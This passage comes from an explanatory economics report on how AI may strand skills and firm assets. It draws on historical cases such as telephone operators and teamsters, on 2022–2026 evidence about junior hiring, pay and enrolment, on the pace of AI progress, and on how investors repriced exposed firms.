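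That transition was slow nationally but very fast in any one place. After two or three years of preparation, an exchange switched over in a few minutes. The number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% immediately after its first changeover. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did so in March 1939. An operator's loss therefore depended on when her own city changed over, which she could not have predicted well from the national average.

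The number of telephone operators grew from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 because the network was expanding faster than machines were replacing people. It was still 153,000 in 1940, but the workforce had aged. The share of operators under 26 had fallen from 69% to 28% in twenty years.

Operators who lived through a changeover were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators at the next census, a reduction of a third from the 24% who would otherwise have stayed. Women over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working, and the operators who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. A government survey from the time followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later the telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards. Many of them had been unemployed for a while and earned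 less afterwards.

The next generation did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross find no fall in employment among young women who reached working age after the changeover, because secretarial and restaurant work grew enough to replace the lost jobs. They find worse outcomes in cities dominated by manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand for labour. So the adjustment happened mainly through new entrants, and it depended on demand from other employers.

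The case is a limited guide to the effects of AI. The technology automated one narrow task, so operators could still move into typing and sales jobs. On the other hand, Feigenbaum and Gross think the operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers whose jobs are at risk today would.

### Why a price can fall before the technology arrives

Share prices need not wait for any of this. A share is worth the present value of what the company will earn, so it loses value as soon as investors think worse of the future. Take a company that earns *E* a year, with a discount rate *r*, and suppose there is a chance λ each year that a new technology will end those earnings for good. Its value is

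$$V = \frac{E}{r + \lambda}$$

At a discount rate of 8%, a company that earns $100 million a year is worth $1.25 billion if it faces no threat of obsolescence. If investors come to believe it has a 5% chance of becoming obsolete each year, its value falls 38% to $769 million, even if it has lost no customers. It would regain the lost value if the threat went away.

Human capital behaves the same way. Suppose the 45-year-old on $60,000 learns that her pay has a 5% chance each year of falling permanently by a quarter. At a 3% discount rate, her human capital immediately falls by about $80,000, or 9%.

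In Barnett's model of fossil fuels, the transition also arrives at an uncertain date. Producers extract faster, in what Barnett calls a "run", if they expect a new technology to cause the transition, but not if they expect a tax to. To test which case is closer to reality, Barnett combined events that changed the likelihood of a green transition, such as elections and climate agreements, with movements in the share prices of exposed companies. When a transition became more likely, oil production rose and the oil price fell. This fits an expected technology better than an expected tax, though the effect was statistically significant only for 2009 to 2019.

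Workers cannot rush to sell in quite the same way as oil companies. An oil company can choose when to sell a barrel, because a barrel left in the ground this year is still there next year, but an hour of work not sold today is lost. Workers can still change the timing of their leisure, training and retirement. They might work more overtime now, put off a course that would have paid back over fifteen years, or save more. How far people do this is an open question. Salman, who studies how households respond to the threat of automation, says economists know more about aggregate labour markets than about whether households take such precautions.

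Companies have more room to bring sales forward. A software firm that expects AI to replace its product could sell long contracts at a discount, stop developing the product and pay out the cash. As in Barnett's run, it would sell more now at lower prices. This is an inference by analogy, and rivals or wary customers could easily thwart the strategy.

### Pay that rises before it falls

The expectation of a new technology can raise pay across an occupation. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) explains that young people choose an occupation partly for what it will pay later, so fewer enter one they think may collapse. Employers then have to pay more for the work that still needs doing. This extra pay, the "obsolescence rent", compensates people for acquiring a skill that may soon be worth little.

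A simple case shows the size of it. Divide a career into two halves and ignore discounting. A young person can earn $60,000 a year in a safe occupation throughout. A threatened occupation has a 40% chance of paying only $45,000 in the second half, and whoever enters it cannot leave. To match the safe career, its pay *w* before the collapse must satisfy

$$w + 0.6w + 0.4 \times 45{,}000 = 120{,}000$$

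which gives $63,750, a premium of about 6%. Someone with only half a career left can collect the premium and retire before the risk matters. The theory therefore predicts that older people will be keener than the young to enter a threatened occupation, which is unusual. It also predicts that pay will overshoot when the technology comes. Too many people are still in the occupation at that moment, so pay drops below the level at which it will eventually settle.

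Cavounidis and colleagues tested this on teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. The United States had about 10,000 motor trucks on its roads in 1910 and more than a million by 1920. The number of teamsters fell from about 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920, while they were still in demand, and then to 178,000 in 1930. Men in their early twenties in 1910 became teamsters over the following decade at only about two thirds of the earlier rate, while the oldest workers became more likely to enter than before. Teamsters' pay rose by 8.1% relative to other trades between 1913–16 and 1919, then fell by 19.8% in a single year.

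The evidence on pay is weaker than the evidence on age. It consists of union wage scales in five cities, the 8.1% rise is only marginally significant, and it happened during a world war that might have increased the demand for haulage. The researchers reply that railway freight hardly grew in those years. They also looked at 301 modern occupations, using Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 forecast of which jobs computers would eliminate. Between 2005 and 2019, pay in an occupation rated certain to disappear grew about 0.37% a year faster than in one rated completely safe, or 5.3% over the whole period. Employment grew 3.5% a year more slowly, and the workforce aged faster. Among occupations that were still holding up, the pay gap shrinks to about 3%, so the rent seems real but small.

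A rise in pay is therefore poor evidence that a skill is safe, and the age of the people entering an occupation may be better evidence of what workers believe. The rent also affects how much of a later loss counts as stranded, because someone who accepted extra pay for a known risk has already been partly compensated.

AI probably won't leave time for any of this. Teamsters had most of a decade between the first serious warnings and the collapse. If demand for a skill falls within a year or two of the first warning, young people would have no time to avoid the occupation and employers would have no reason to pay a premium, so pay would simply fall.

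### Where displaced workers can go

The retirement calculation covers shrinking occupations. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) study how quickly workers fill growing occupations and find that the speed depends on how specific the new skills are.

When a technology raises demand for some kind of work, employers in that field offer higher pay. If workers elsewhere already do similar tasks, they move, employment grows quickly and pay soon stops rising. If the tasks are very different from those done elsewhere, hardly anyone in mid-career can move and pay stays high. The high pay attracts young people who have not yet chosen their training, and who compare the present value of a career in the new work with that of other careers. Employment then grows only as each cohort of entrants replaces a retiring one.

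Adão and colleagues compare two American episodes. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines increased the demand for manufacturing workers, and employment in the affected occupations grew within two decades. Older and younger workers moved into them at similar rates. After 1980, information technology raised pay in the occupations that used it most, but their share of employment began to rise only after 2000. Workers over 30 hardly moved into them. The tasks in these occupations differed from other people's work much more than factory work had in 1900.

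The comparison is limited to men, and because nobody recorded the tasks of every occupation in 1900, it relies on the assumption that occupations ranked then roughly as they did in 1980. But the order of events after 1980 is hard to explain in other ways. If firms had been slow to want computer skills, pay would have risen slowly too.

A twenty-year gap between the rise in pay and the rise in employment would last the rest of a 45-year-old's working life. If the work that AI creates resembles the work it replaces, such as checking contracts that software has drafted, displaced workers might move into it within a few years. If the growing occupations are nursing and electrical work, most of the new jobs will not go to former paralegals, and the adjustment will take until people now at school start work. These two scenarios are inferences, since Adão and colleagues did not study AI.

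### How quickly will firms adopt AI?

The best evidence that the revaluation could happen quickly is the pace at which AI models are improving. From August to October 2026, the independent evaluator METR examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

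METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI progress is running at 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Still, even at the middle of that range, a worker who plans around what AI could do last year is using outdated information.

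Speed matters to workers even if the same number of them lose their jobs in the end. In the model in Levy Yeyati's *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), displaced workers queue for a limited number of retraining places. Faster adoption concentrates the same total displacement into fewer years, so the queue outgrows the available places and some people leave the labour force for good. Suppose, for illustration, that there are places each year for 4% of an occupation's original workforce. If demand halves over ten years, about 2.5% need a place each year and nobody waits. If it halves over five years, 7.5% need one each year. After those five years, 17.5% of the original workforce is still waiting, and clearing the queue takes more than four further years.

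The case for slow diffusion is that organisations may take a long time to use what a technology can already do. AT&T had a strong reason to automate telephone switching, since operators made up about half of its workforce, but doing so took most of a century. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that almost everything else in the business depended on how operators worked, so the company had to change its other activities along with the machines before it could replace them. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the equipment improved or towns grew. Regulators also had to approve each changeover.

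Motor trucks took off slowly for similar reasons. They needed better roads, mechanics and credit, and in 1913 hauling light loads still cost less per mile with horses than with petrol trucks. The First World War then gave manufacturers large orders and thousands of soldiers some experience of trucks, and in 1918 a *Scientific American* writer guessed that it had brought adoption forward by perhaps twenty years. Energy systems have changed even more slowly. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) contrast global energy transitions, which took decades to centuries, with the quick, mostly incremental changes that optimists cite.

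The historical record points to slow diffusion, but AI is likely to spread faster than the dial telephone for two reasons. Switching to dial required new machinery in the exchange and a new telephone in every home, whereas most offices can use AI on the computers they already have. AT&T also usually had no local competitor, so it could wait without losing customers, but a law firm or software company that waits may lose clients to a competitor that has organised its work around AI from the start. The interdependence of tasks remains an obstacle, and METR's findings provide little evidence about it because they mostly concern tasks with clear answers. The most likely result is that some employers change within a year or two while others in the same trade take decades. The same skill would then lose its value at very different times for different workers, as happened in Lawrence and Lowell.

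### The probable order

No study has followed share prices, hiring, wages, house prices and the size of an occupation through the same episode. The order below is an inference from the mechanisms above and from the histories of operators and teamsters, and the times are rough guesses.

| What changes | How soon after the news | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Days to months | Investors trade daily and price in decades of future earnings |
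| Hiring | Months to two years | An employer can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone |
| Wages | One to five years, perhaps after a rise | Employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff, and scarce entrants can push it up at first |
| House prices | Several years | They follow local incomes, and owners can wait for a better offer |
| Size of the occupation | A decade or more | Retirement removes only a few per cent a year, and growing demand can hide the loss |

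The teamsters' pay collapsed in a year, while their numbers took a decade to halve, which supports placing wages ahead of occupation size. The operators' case supports placing size last, at least nationally. The position of house prices is the least certain. Home buyers look ahead as investors do, so in a town that depends on one threatened employer, prices could fall before anybody's pay does.

The order would also change if employers cut whole departments at once. Employment in the occupation would then fall as quickly as hiring, as it did for the operators in each city, and the 37.5% would have to look for work at the same time.

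## What do wages and hiring show so far?

By late 2026, American employers were hiring noticeably fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI, but pay for people already in those occupations had hardly changed. Economists broadly agree on this but disagree about how far the fall in hiring extends beyond the companies in the best data set, and whether AI caused it.

### Fewer young recruits

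The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

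Experienced workers show no such gap. Employment among people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the sample as a whole, so there is no sign of mass job loss.

Employers hired fewer beginners, but young people who already had exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Departure rates fell everywhere after 2022, at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere.

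The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people give its model Claude, separating uses that replace human work from uses that assist with it. Employment of the youngest workers fell by about 10 percentage points more where replacement was one standard deviation more common. This effect shrinks steadily with age and is close to zero for workers over 40, whose employment grew about 2 percentage points faster where assistance was more common.

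The weakness of the ADP data is that ADP's client firms are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell only 2 points behind the least exposed fifth, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference, but the 19% figure is best read as describing white-collar business, not the whole economy.

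Other public data show a similar but weaker pattern. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It finds that young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by roughly an eighth relative to other jobs and to older workers, while the absolute number of young people in exposed jobs was almost unchanged. In the earlier episodes it examines, employment in those jobs fell for both age groups, so the recent split between young and old is unusual. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that in 2025 Chandar himself found no systematic difference between exposed and other occupations in this survey. The two results are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 are too small a group to move the total much.

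### Danish firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

ADP's records do not show which employers use AI. For Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected this information through a survey, reported in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded, from eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, lawyers, journalists, software developers and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard matched the answers to government records and compared how pay and hours had changed for AI users and non-users since ChatGPT appeared.

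By December 2024, using AI had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result holds in each of the eleven occupations, and even for people who used a chatbot every day or reported large productivity gains.

Where employers encouraged AI use, bought the tools and trained their staff, 93% of these workers had tried a chatbot at work and 28% used one daily. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, which is probably one reason neither hours nor pay changed.

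Humlum and Vestergaard's main challenge to the American study is their finding on hiring. They found the same decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed Danish occupations. But workplaces that encouraged AI use had not cut their young staff any more than those that did not, which suggests that something else was holding back hiring at both kinds of workplace.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss much of AI's effect. A firm may stop recruiting juniors because it expects to adopt AI next year. An accounting firm that adopts AI may also win clients from a rival that has not, and if the rival then stops hiring graduates, the comparison would show more harm at the firm without AI. Firms that adopt may also have been doing well already. Some American research does find slower junior hiring inside adopting firms, so the question is open in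 the United States too.

The Danish data also end eighteen months before ADP's. I think they are strong evidence that chatbots had not changed established workers' pay by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence about hiring in 2026, when AI systems could do far more of a junior employee's work.

### The graduates of 2026

Unemployment among recent college graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers, though it should have if AI were keeping beginners out of work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses Current Population Survey data for June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate usually runs nearly two percentage points above the rest of the year. The rate also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree.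 The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but have not started looking. Counting them adds nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale, a nonpartisan research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment in the wider labour market. The lab had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier. At that time, Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) attributed weak hiring to sluggish demand, inflation and restructuring.

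Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, scored each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates typically took before ChatGPT. They then used Census Bureau records to track graduates' employment and earnings for a fixed time after graduation. In the version the bureau published in September 2026, graduates of the most exposed majors start out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Part of the fall in earnings comes from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

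The two studies measure different things. Fairlie and Wu mostly look at graduates as one group, in which gains in nursing can hide losses in computing, and a programmer who takes a job in a shop does not count as unemployed. Still, the shift into jobs that do not require a degree cannot be very large overall. *Class of 2026*, from the Washington think tank EPI, reports that the share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly in three years and was higher as recently as 2017.

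### Has pay fallen?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in employees' base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, at any age. Because a halt in hiring beginners can raise average pay, they also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new recruits. Pay rose slightly more slowly for stayers in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link to exposure, while for older recruits it rose a little faster in exposed jobs. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed work.

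Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, report the opposite combination, lower pay and no loss of jobs, in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using Anthropic's data on actual use. In occupations where people use Claude heavily, real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. It was concentrated among the lowest paid, with service workers down 24% and top earners unaffected.

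A 24% fall should be obvious in payroll records, but nothing like it appears in ADP's. Average pay in an occupation also changes when the people in it change. Low-paid workers got unusually large raises in 2021 and 2022, so their pay growth was likely to slow afterwards with or without AI. I give the 24% estimate less weight than the payroll data, which follow individual workers.

Falling prices are easier to detect in freelance work, because clients agree a new price for each job and no employer protects existing pay. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied Upwork, a large online marketplace. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs that writers, editors and proofreaders got each month fell by 2% relative to other freelancers, and their earnings fell by 5.2%, which implies about 3% less per job. Those with strong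 records of past work fared no better. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that advertisements for writing and coding jobs on a similar platform fell by 21% within eight months of the release, relative to work that depends more on manual skill.

Software affected translators before chatbots existed. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American regions from 2010 to 2023 and found that translator jobs grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that there would otherwise have been about 28,000 more of these jobs.

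The freelance studies show pay falling within months, as one would expect where nothing keeps it from falling. Salaried pay may be following more slowly. However, the studies cover the first months of a much weaker technology than today's, and a writer who loses work on one platform may find it elsewhere.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Interest rates are the most common alternative explanation to AI. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and firms that borrow to grow tend to stop hiring first. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a reply by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, accepts that rates affect overall employment but finds that they poorly explain why beginners fared so much worse. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity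 only reduces the estimated gap for the youngest workers from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap has also kept widening since rates came down. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work.

Another possible explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting the mistake. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the earlier rise by about November 2022, but a simple correction would not produce the 17 that followed. Removing technology firms from the data makes little difference, which counts against both over-hiring and a 2022 change in American tax law that made software development more expensive.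 Yet the decline was already under way when ChatGPT appeared, so the chatbot cannot have started it.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Juniors may learn less when their colleagues are at home, and the jobs people can do from home are often the jobs AI can help with. Some researchers, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. In the ADP data it accounts for little, and the estimated gap is still 15 points after controlling for it. Fairlie and Wu find some sign that 2026 graduates had higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

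Adjusting for education changes the gap most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms it falls from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the effect of AI exposure is hard to separate from the effect of employing graduates. The 18-point estimate is better if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, because the adjustment then removes part of AI's real effect, but the 9-point estimate is better if the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates.

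Some companies may also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, since investors would rather hear about efficiency than weak sales. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI a convenient scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. This is a good reason to distrust layoff announcements, but the payroll evidence doesn't depend on them and concerns people who were never hired. Andreessen's date is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because the shortfall had already reached 15% by July 2025. Either chatbots could already do a useful part of a beginner's work, employers were acting on what they expected AI to do, or much of the early shortfall had another cause.

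To separate these explanations, researchers would need monthly records of every worker's age, occupation and pay, and of whether their employer uses AI. ADP's data don't identify firms, so researchers can't match them to AI use. Denmark has the right records, and repeating the Danish comparison for 2025 and 2026 would probably tell us more than any other single study. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss in the state. Its early results suggest higher layoff rates among exposed graduates there, which neither the ADP nor the Danish data show.

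A recovery in hiring may help show whether weak demand or AI is keeping beginners out. The gap should narrow as hiring recovers if the cause is weak demand, and keep growing if it is AI. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw evidence in September that the recovery in the American labour market was regaining momentum.

### What mathematicians and students expect

The value of human capital depends on expected earnings, so people's expectations are evidence of a revaluation that does not yet show in wages. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) collected 268 anonymous survey responses from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. More than three quarters said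 the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation to do research, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, often because they feared falling behind. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and before the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

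The survey probably overstates the average level of worry, since worried people are more likely to answer a questionnaire about AI. It also measures only the direction of the change, not its size, so a researcher whose chance of an academic career fell from 50% to 45% counts the same as one who gave up.

Mathematicians whose chances of an academic career fall won't necessarily lose income, since many could earn more in finance or software than at a university. The formula for human capital includes only earnings, so it would leave out the loss of the career they wanted. But the fallback jobs also depend on mathematical and programming skill, and AI is improving at both.

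Students' choices of subject are firmer evidence because they are hard to reverse. *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026) shows flat total enrolment in the United States. Enrolment in computer and information science, however, is down 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level. Enrolment in health subjects grew at all three levels, including by 6.2% at four-year colleges. Computing enrolment was already falling before this autumn.

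The graduate enrolment figure is weaker evidence of AI's effect than the others. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports that first-time, full-time enrolment across American graduate programmes in science, engineering and health fell by about 10% between 2024 and 2025. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists affordability, new limits on federal loans and uncertainty about AI in technology fields as causes of the decline in master's enrolment.

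Students usually respond to changes in the job market, whatever the cause. A research note from the Federal Reserve (2025) cites several studies in which stronger demand for workers in a field led more students to take degrees in it. The drop in computing students therefore shows that young people think less of computing careers, but not why. EIG, another Washington think tank, finds in *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* that students have not abandoned subjects exposed to AI in general. They may expect the content of those degrees to change with the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists, who rated more than 180 majors by the automation risk of the jobs their graduates take, think students may now be reacting to the job market in less than the few years it used to take.

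Young men avoided becoming wagon drivers in the 1910s, and the resulting shortage raised drivers' pay before it collapsed. Something similar could happen to programmers around 2030, when this autumn's smaller classes graduate. The drop in enrollment can't explain the present shortfall of young workers, because most of the missing students would still be in college.

### Which skills have lost value

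Studies have measured losses among freelancers who sell writing and among people starting out in work that AI can do largely by itself, such as routine programming and customer support. Job growth for translators has also slowed, though this is mostly evidence about older software.

How much beginners lose depends on how long the pay gap lasts. A 22-year-old who expects to earn $60,000 a year until 65 has human capital of about $1.44 million at a 3% discount rate. If she earns 13% less, as graduates of the most exposed majors do at first, she loses about $7,600 if the gap closes after a year, $38,000 if it fades evenly over ten years, and $187,000 if it never closes. Most people who have graduated since ChatGPT appeared chose their major before it did, so their loss is probably the clearest case so far of human capital that AI may have stranded.

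Experienced employees in exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers and established software developers, show no measured loss.

The gains are smaller and less certain. Employment of workers over 40 has grown slightly faster in occupations where AI mostly assists people and in those that rely on knowledge gained through practice. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation, often into IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Some would have moved up without AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard found that too few switched to raise average earnings.

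## How have investors repriced exposed firms?

Investors had repriced exposed firms by late 2026, although pay in exposed occupations had hardly changed. In the weeks after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they bid up shares in companies whose employees do work that AI can do. In early 2026 they sold shares in companies whose products AI might replace, and American software firms lost about $1 trillion of market value in two weeks. In both cases share prices moved before most of the expected gains or losses showed up in profits.

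### What a firm can lose

A power company's main assets are physical and appear in its accounts, while a software company or a publisher depends mostly on intangible assets. Under American and international accounting rules, a company that builds intangible assets itself generally records the cost as an expense when it spends the money, though some software development is an exception. Intangible assets appear on a balance sheet mainly when one company buys them from another.

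Suppose two education companies own similar libraries of worked answers. One spent $50 million writing its library over ten years, and the other has just bought its library for $50 million. If a chatbot makes both libraries worthless, the second company writes off $50 million and the first writes off nothing, though both have lost a similar asset. For the first company, the share price may be the only public sign of the loss.

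| Asset | How AI could strand it | What may protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Rivals or customers can rewrite it cheaply | Tests, upkeep and links to other systems |
| Content library | A chatbot answers the same questions | Private or constantly updated material |
| Customer list | Customers build their own tool or leave for a cheaper one | Trust and the trouble of switching |
| Training system | The firm stops hiring the juniors it was built for | A continuing need for experienced staff |
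| Organisational know-how | Routines designed for people no longer fit the work | Judgment that carries over to new routines |

A firm can also strand its own know-how by cutting too many people. Abrams, of the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, warns that companies that stop hiring young workers will eventually lack managers trained in-house, and that customer relationships and staff trust are hard to rebuild. Job cuts may still raise the share price at first, because the savings appear before these losses do.

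### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Nobody will pay much more for software than it would cost to build an equally good replacement. If that cost falls, the most a vendor can charge also falls, even if the software works as before.

The port of Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, shows how far the cost of writing code has fallen. Sumner (2026) moved its 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He ran up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed a year. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, they would have cost $750,000, so using Claude cut the cost by 78%, not counting Sumner's own time.

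Sumner is not a neutral judge, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. But Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June. The port broke 19 things that had worked before, and the team has fixed them all.

The rewrite succeeded partly because Bun already had a test suite that made over a million checks and did not depend on the programming language, so the agents could compare the new code's behaviour with the old code's. Cheap rewriting lowered the value of the code and probably raised the value of the tests. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software engineer quoted in Willison (2026), drew the related conclusion that programming languages lock projects in less and less.

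Bun's code was also free to copy long before the port, so Anthropic presumably bought the company for the people who built Bun and the many programmers who rely on it, who download it over 22 million times a month. Neither group became easier to replace in those 11 days.

### Why customers have not left yet

Writing the code is only one of the costs a customer faces in replacing a product. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists the others, which include checking the new tool, moving data into it, hosting it, repairing it and bearing the cost when it fails. The figures below, in thousands of dollars, are invented for a company that pays $120,000 a year for a subscription and is deciding what to do for the next five years.

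| | Before AI agents | Cheaper writing | Cheaper writing and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Checking it and moving the data | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Five years of hosting and repairs | 400 | 400 | 250 |
| Total cost of building | 1,000 | 600 | 450 |
| Five years of subscription | 600 | 600 | 600 |

In the second column, writing costs 80% less, but the company only breaks even by building. Building clearly pays only when upkeep gets cheaper too. Even at break-even, though, the vendor can no longer raise its price without giving the customer a reason to build, whereas before it could have raised it by two thirds. The vendor may therefore lose value without losing any subscribers, much as the inventory clerks lost earnings without losing their jobs.

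Malo and colleagues find few signs that customers are leaving software vendors. Packaged software's share of American software investment rose from 46.3% in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share of software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. However, the official figures value in-house software by what firms pay their programmers, so they would not show the gain if a team built twice as much on the same payroll. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the tool with coding agents. The survey did not measure how much money the vendors lost.

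Malo and colleagues also describe the Craft suite, which contrasts with Bun. In the autumn of 2026, its developers set out to copy twelve well-known programs, including Photoshop, Word and Excel, and produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. They rate the typical application as about half ready for real work. Unlike Sumner, they presumably could not run the original makers' tests.

### Which firms gained from ChatGPT

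Economists usually measure how investors react to news with an event study. They pick a date, work out how much each share would normally have moved given the rest of the market, and treat the remainder as the effect of the news. In its simplest form,

$$AR = r - \beta\, r_m$$

where *r* is the share's return, *r_m* is the market's return, β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and *AR* is the abnormal return. If a share with a β of 1.2 falls 5% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −3.8%.

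In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2024), Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues measured how share prices responded to ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They had a language model judge which of 19,265 work tasks a tool like ChatGPT could help with, and averaged the answers for each occupation. They used millions of online professional profiles to find the mix of occupations at each listed American company, then sorted the companies into five groups by the exposure of their workforce. Over the next two weeks, shares in the most exposed group outperformed those in the least exposed by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% in total, and the gain did not reverse afterwards. The result also held within industries and when technology companies were excluded.

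Eisfeldt and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to firms replacing labour. After the release, occupations one standard deviation more exposed had 8% fewer job advertisements and 0.6% lower hourly pay. Both effects were larger where AI could do an occupation's core tasks, as with proofreaders, than where it helped with side tasks, as with financial managers. Exposed companies' profits rose. On this evidence, shareholders gained part of what workers in those occupations lost.

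Not every exposed firm gained. In an earlier version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that finance and transport shares fell overall. Among property companies, more exposed firms did worse than less exposed ones, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to displace them.

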